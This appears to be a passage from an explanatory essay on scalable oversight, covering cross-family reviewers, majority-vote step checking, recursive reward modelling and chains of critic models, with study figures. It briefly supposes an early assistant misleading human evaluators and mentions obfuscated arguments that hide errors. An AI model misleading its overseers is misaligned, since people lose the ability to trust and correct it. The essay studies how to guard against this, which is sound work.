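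Using a reviewer from a different model family helps somewhat. In one part of the search, a model from another company found errors in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that same-family reviewers had approved. But over the whole search, this kind of review accounted for only about 3% of the candidates that Agarwal's process eliminated.

Voting can still work well when errors vary from one attempt to the next. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a model check each solution to a mathematics problem 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. The votes matched the researchers' own labels on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single check. They also had the model criticise and revise a single check. Training a new checker on the revised checks worked better than training it on unrevised ones, but not as well as training it on the step-by-step votes. Voting is useful for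 reducing careless mistakes, but an important objection still needs to be tested.

### How far critics can be stacked

If a second critic can check the first, a third could check the second, and so on. Leike and his co-authors proposed a general version of this idea, recursive reward modelling, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). Developers train the first assistant on human judgements alone. It then helps people evaluate the work of a second, more capable assistant, which is trained on these assisted judgements and in turn helps people evaluate a third. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) gives an example in which separate agents assess road widths, traffic flow and public transport, so that a person doesn't have to evaluate them all unaided.

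The proposal depends on each assistant having a simpler and narrower task than the model it helps to evaluate. Leike and his co-authors also note that people do less of the evaluation as the chain grows. If an early assistant misleads people, their judgements will pass its mistakes on to the next assistant.

A chain of critics for `n_lists` could look like this:

1. Is the function correct?
2. Does it return the wrong result when n is 0?
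3. What does `[[]] * 0` return?

Each question is narrower than the one before, and a computer can answer the last one. If each critic only rates the previous critique as reasonable, the questions never get narrower, so a longer chain takes more work without adding much evidence.

Adding more levels of critique doesn't reliably improve accuracy. In the experiments by Wen, Lou and colleagues, a third level raised accuracy on both exams where people had written everything, from 60.9% to 67.2% in English and from 90.6% to 93.8% in mathematics. But when people worked with answers and critiques written by AI, the third level lowered their accuracy in three of four settings. On the harder mathematics questions, accuracy fell from 70.3% to 65.6% with the larger of two models. Because there were so few questions, some of these changes could be due to chance. When Qwen2.5 14B worked alone on difficult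 competition problems, its accuracy rose from 31.7% to 34.6% with one level of critique, but only to 35.2% with two and 35.9% with three.

A developer who uses one critic model to check another should test each level on critiques already known to be right or wrong, because checking only the final verdict wouldn't show which level had gone wrong. The chain of critiques also has to end in something that a person or a test can confirm. That may never happen with an obfuscated argument, where everyone knows there is an error but nobody can locate it.

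### Work without a final test

Marro and colleagues warn against extending their method to areas such as ethics, creative writing and policy, where people disagree about what counts as correct. Elasky and colleagues hope that critics could still break a vague judgement into smaller claims that are easier to check, but they tested only code and puzzles.

Even subjective work usually has parts that someone can check. If a critic says that a detective story is unconvincing because the murderer was abroad in chapter 2, a reader can look up chapter 2. But no passage will prove or disprove the claim that the ending is sentimental. Critiques of research plans often make both kinds of claim. Anyone can confirm that a plan assigns patients to treatments by hospital rather than at random, but an expert has to judge whether this ruins the study.

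Agreement can be better evidence for a critique of a story than for a critique of code. If a story is meant to please readers, and most of its intended readers find the ending sentimental, that is a real problem. A vote among models only predicts what those readers would think, so a developer should compare it with real readers' opinions from time to time. Critiques of policy advice are harder to check because a popular policy can still fail. An evaluator can check the facts and arithmetic now and some of the predictions later. Until then, the evaluator should record the remaining objections as unresolved, and developers should be cautious about using them as training data.
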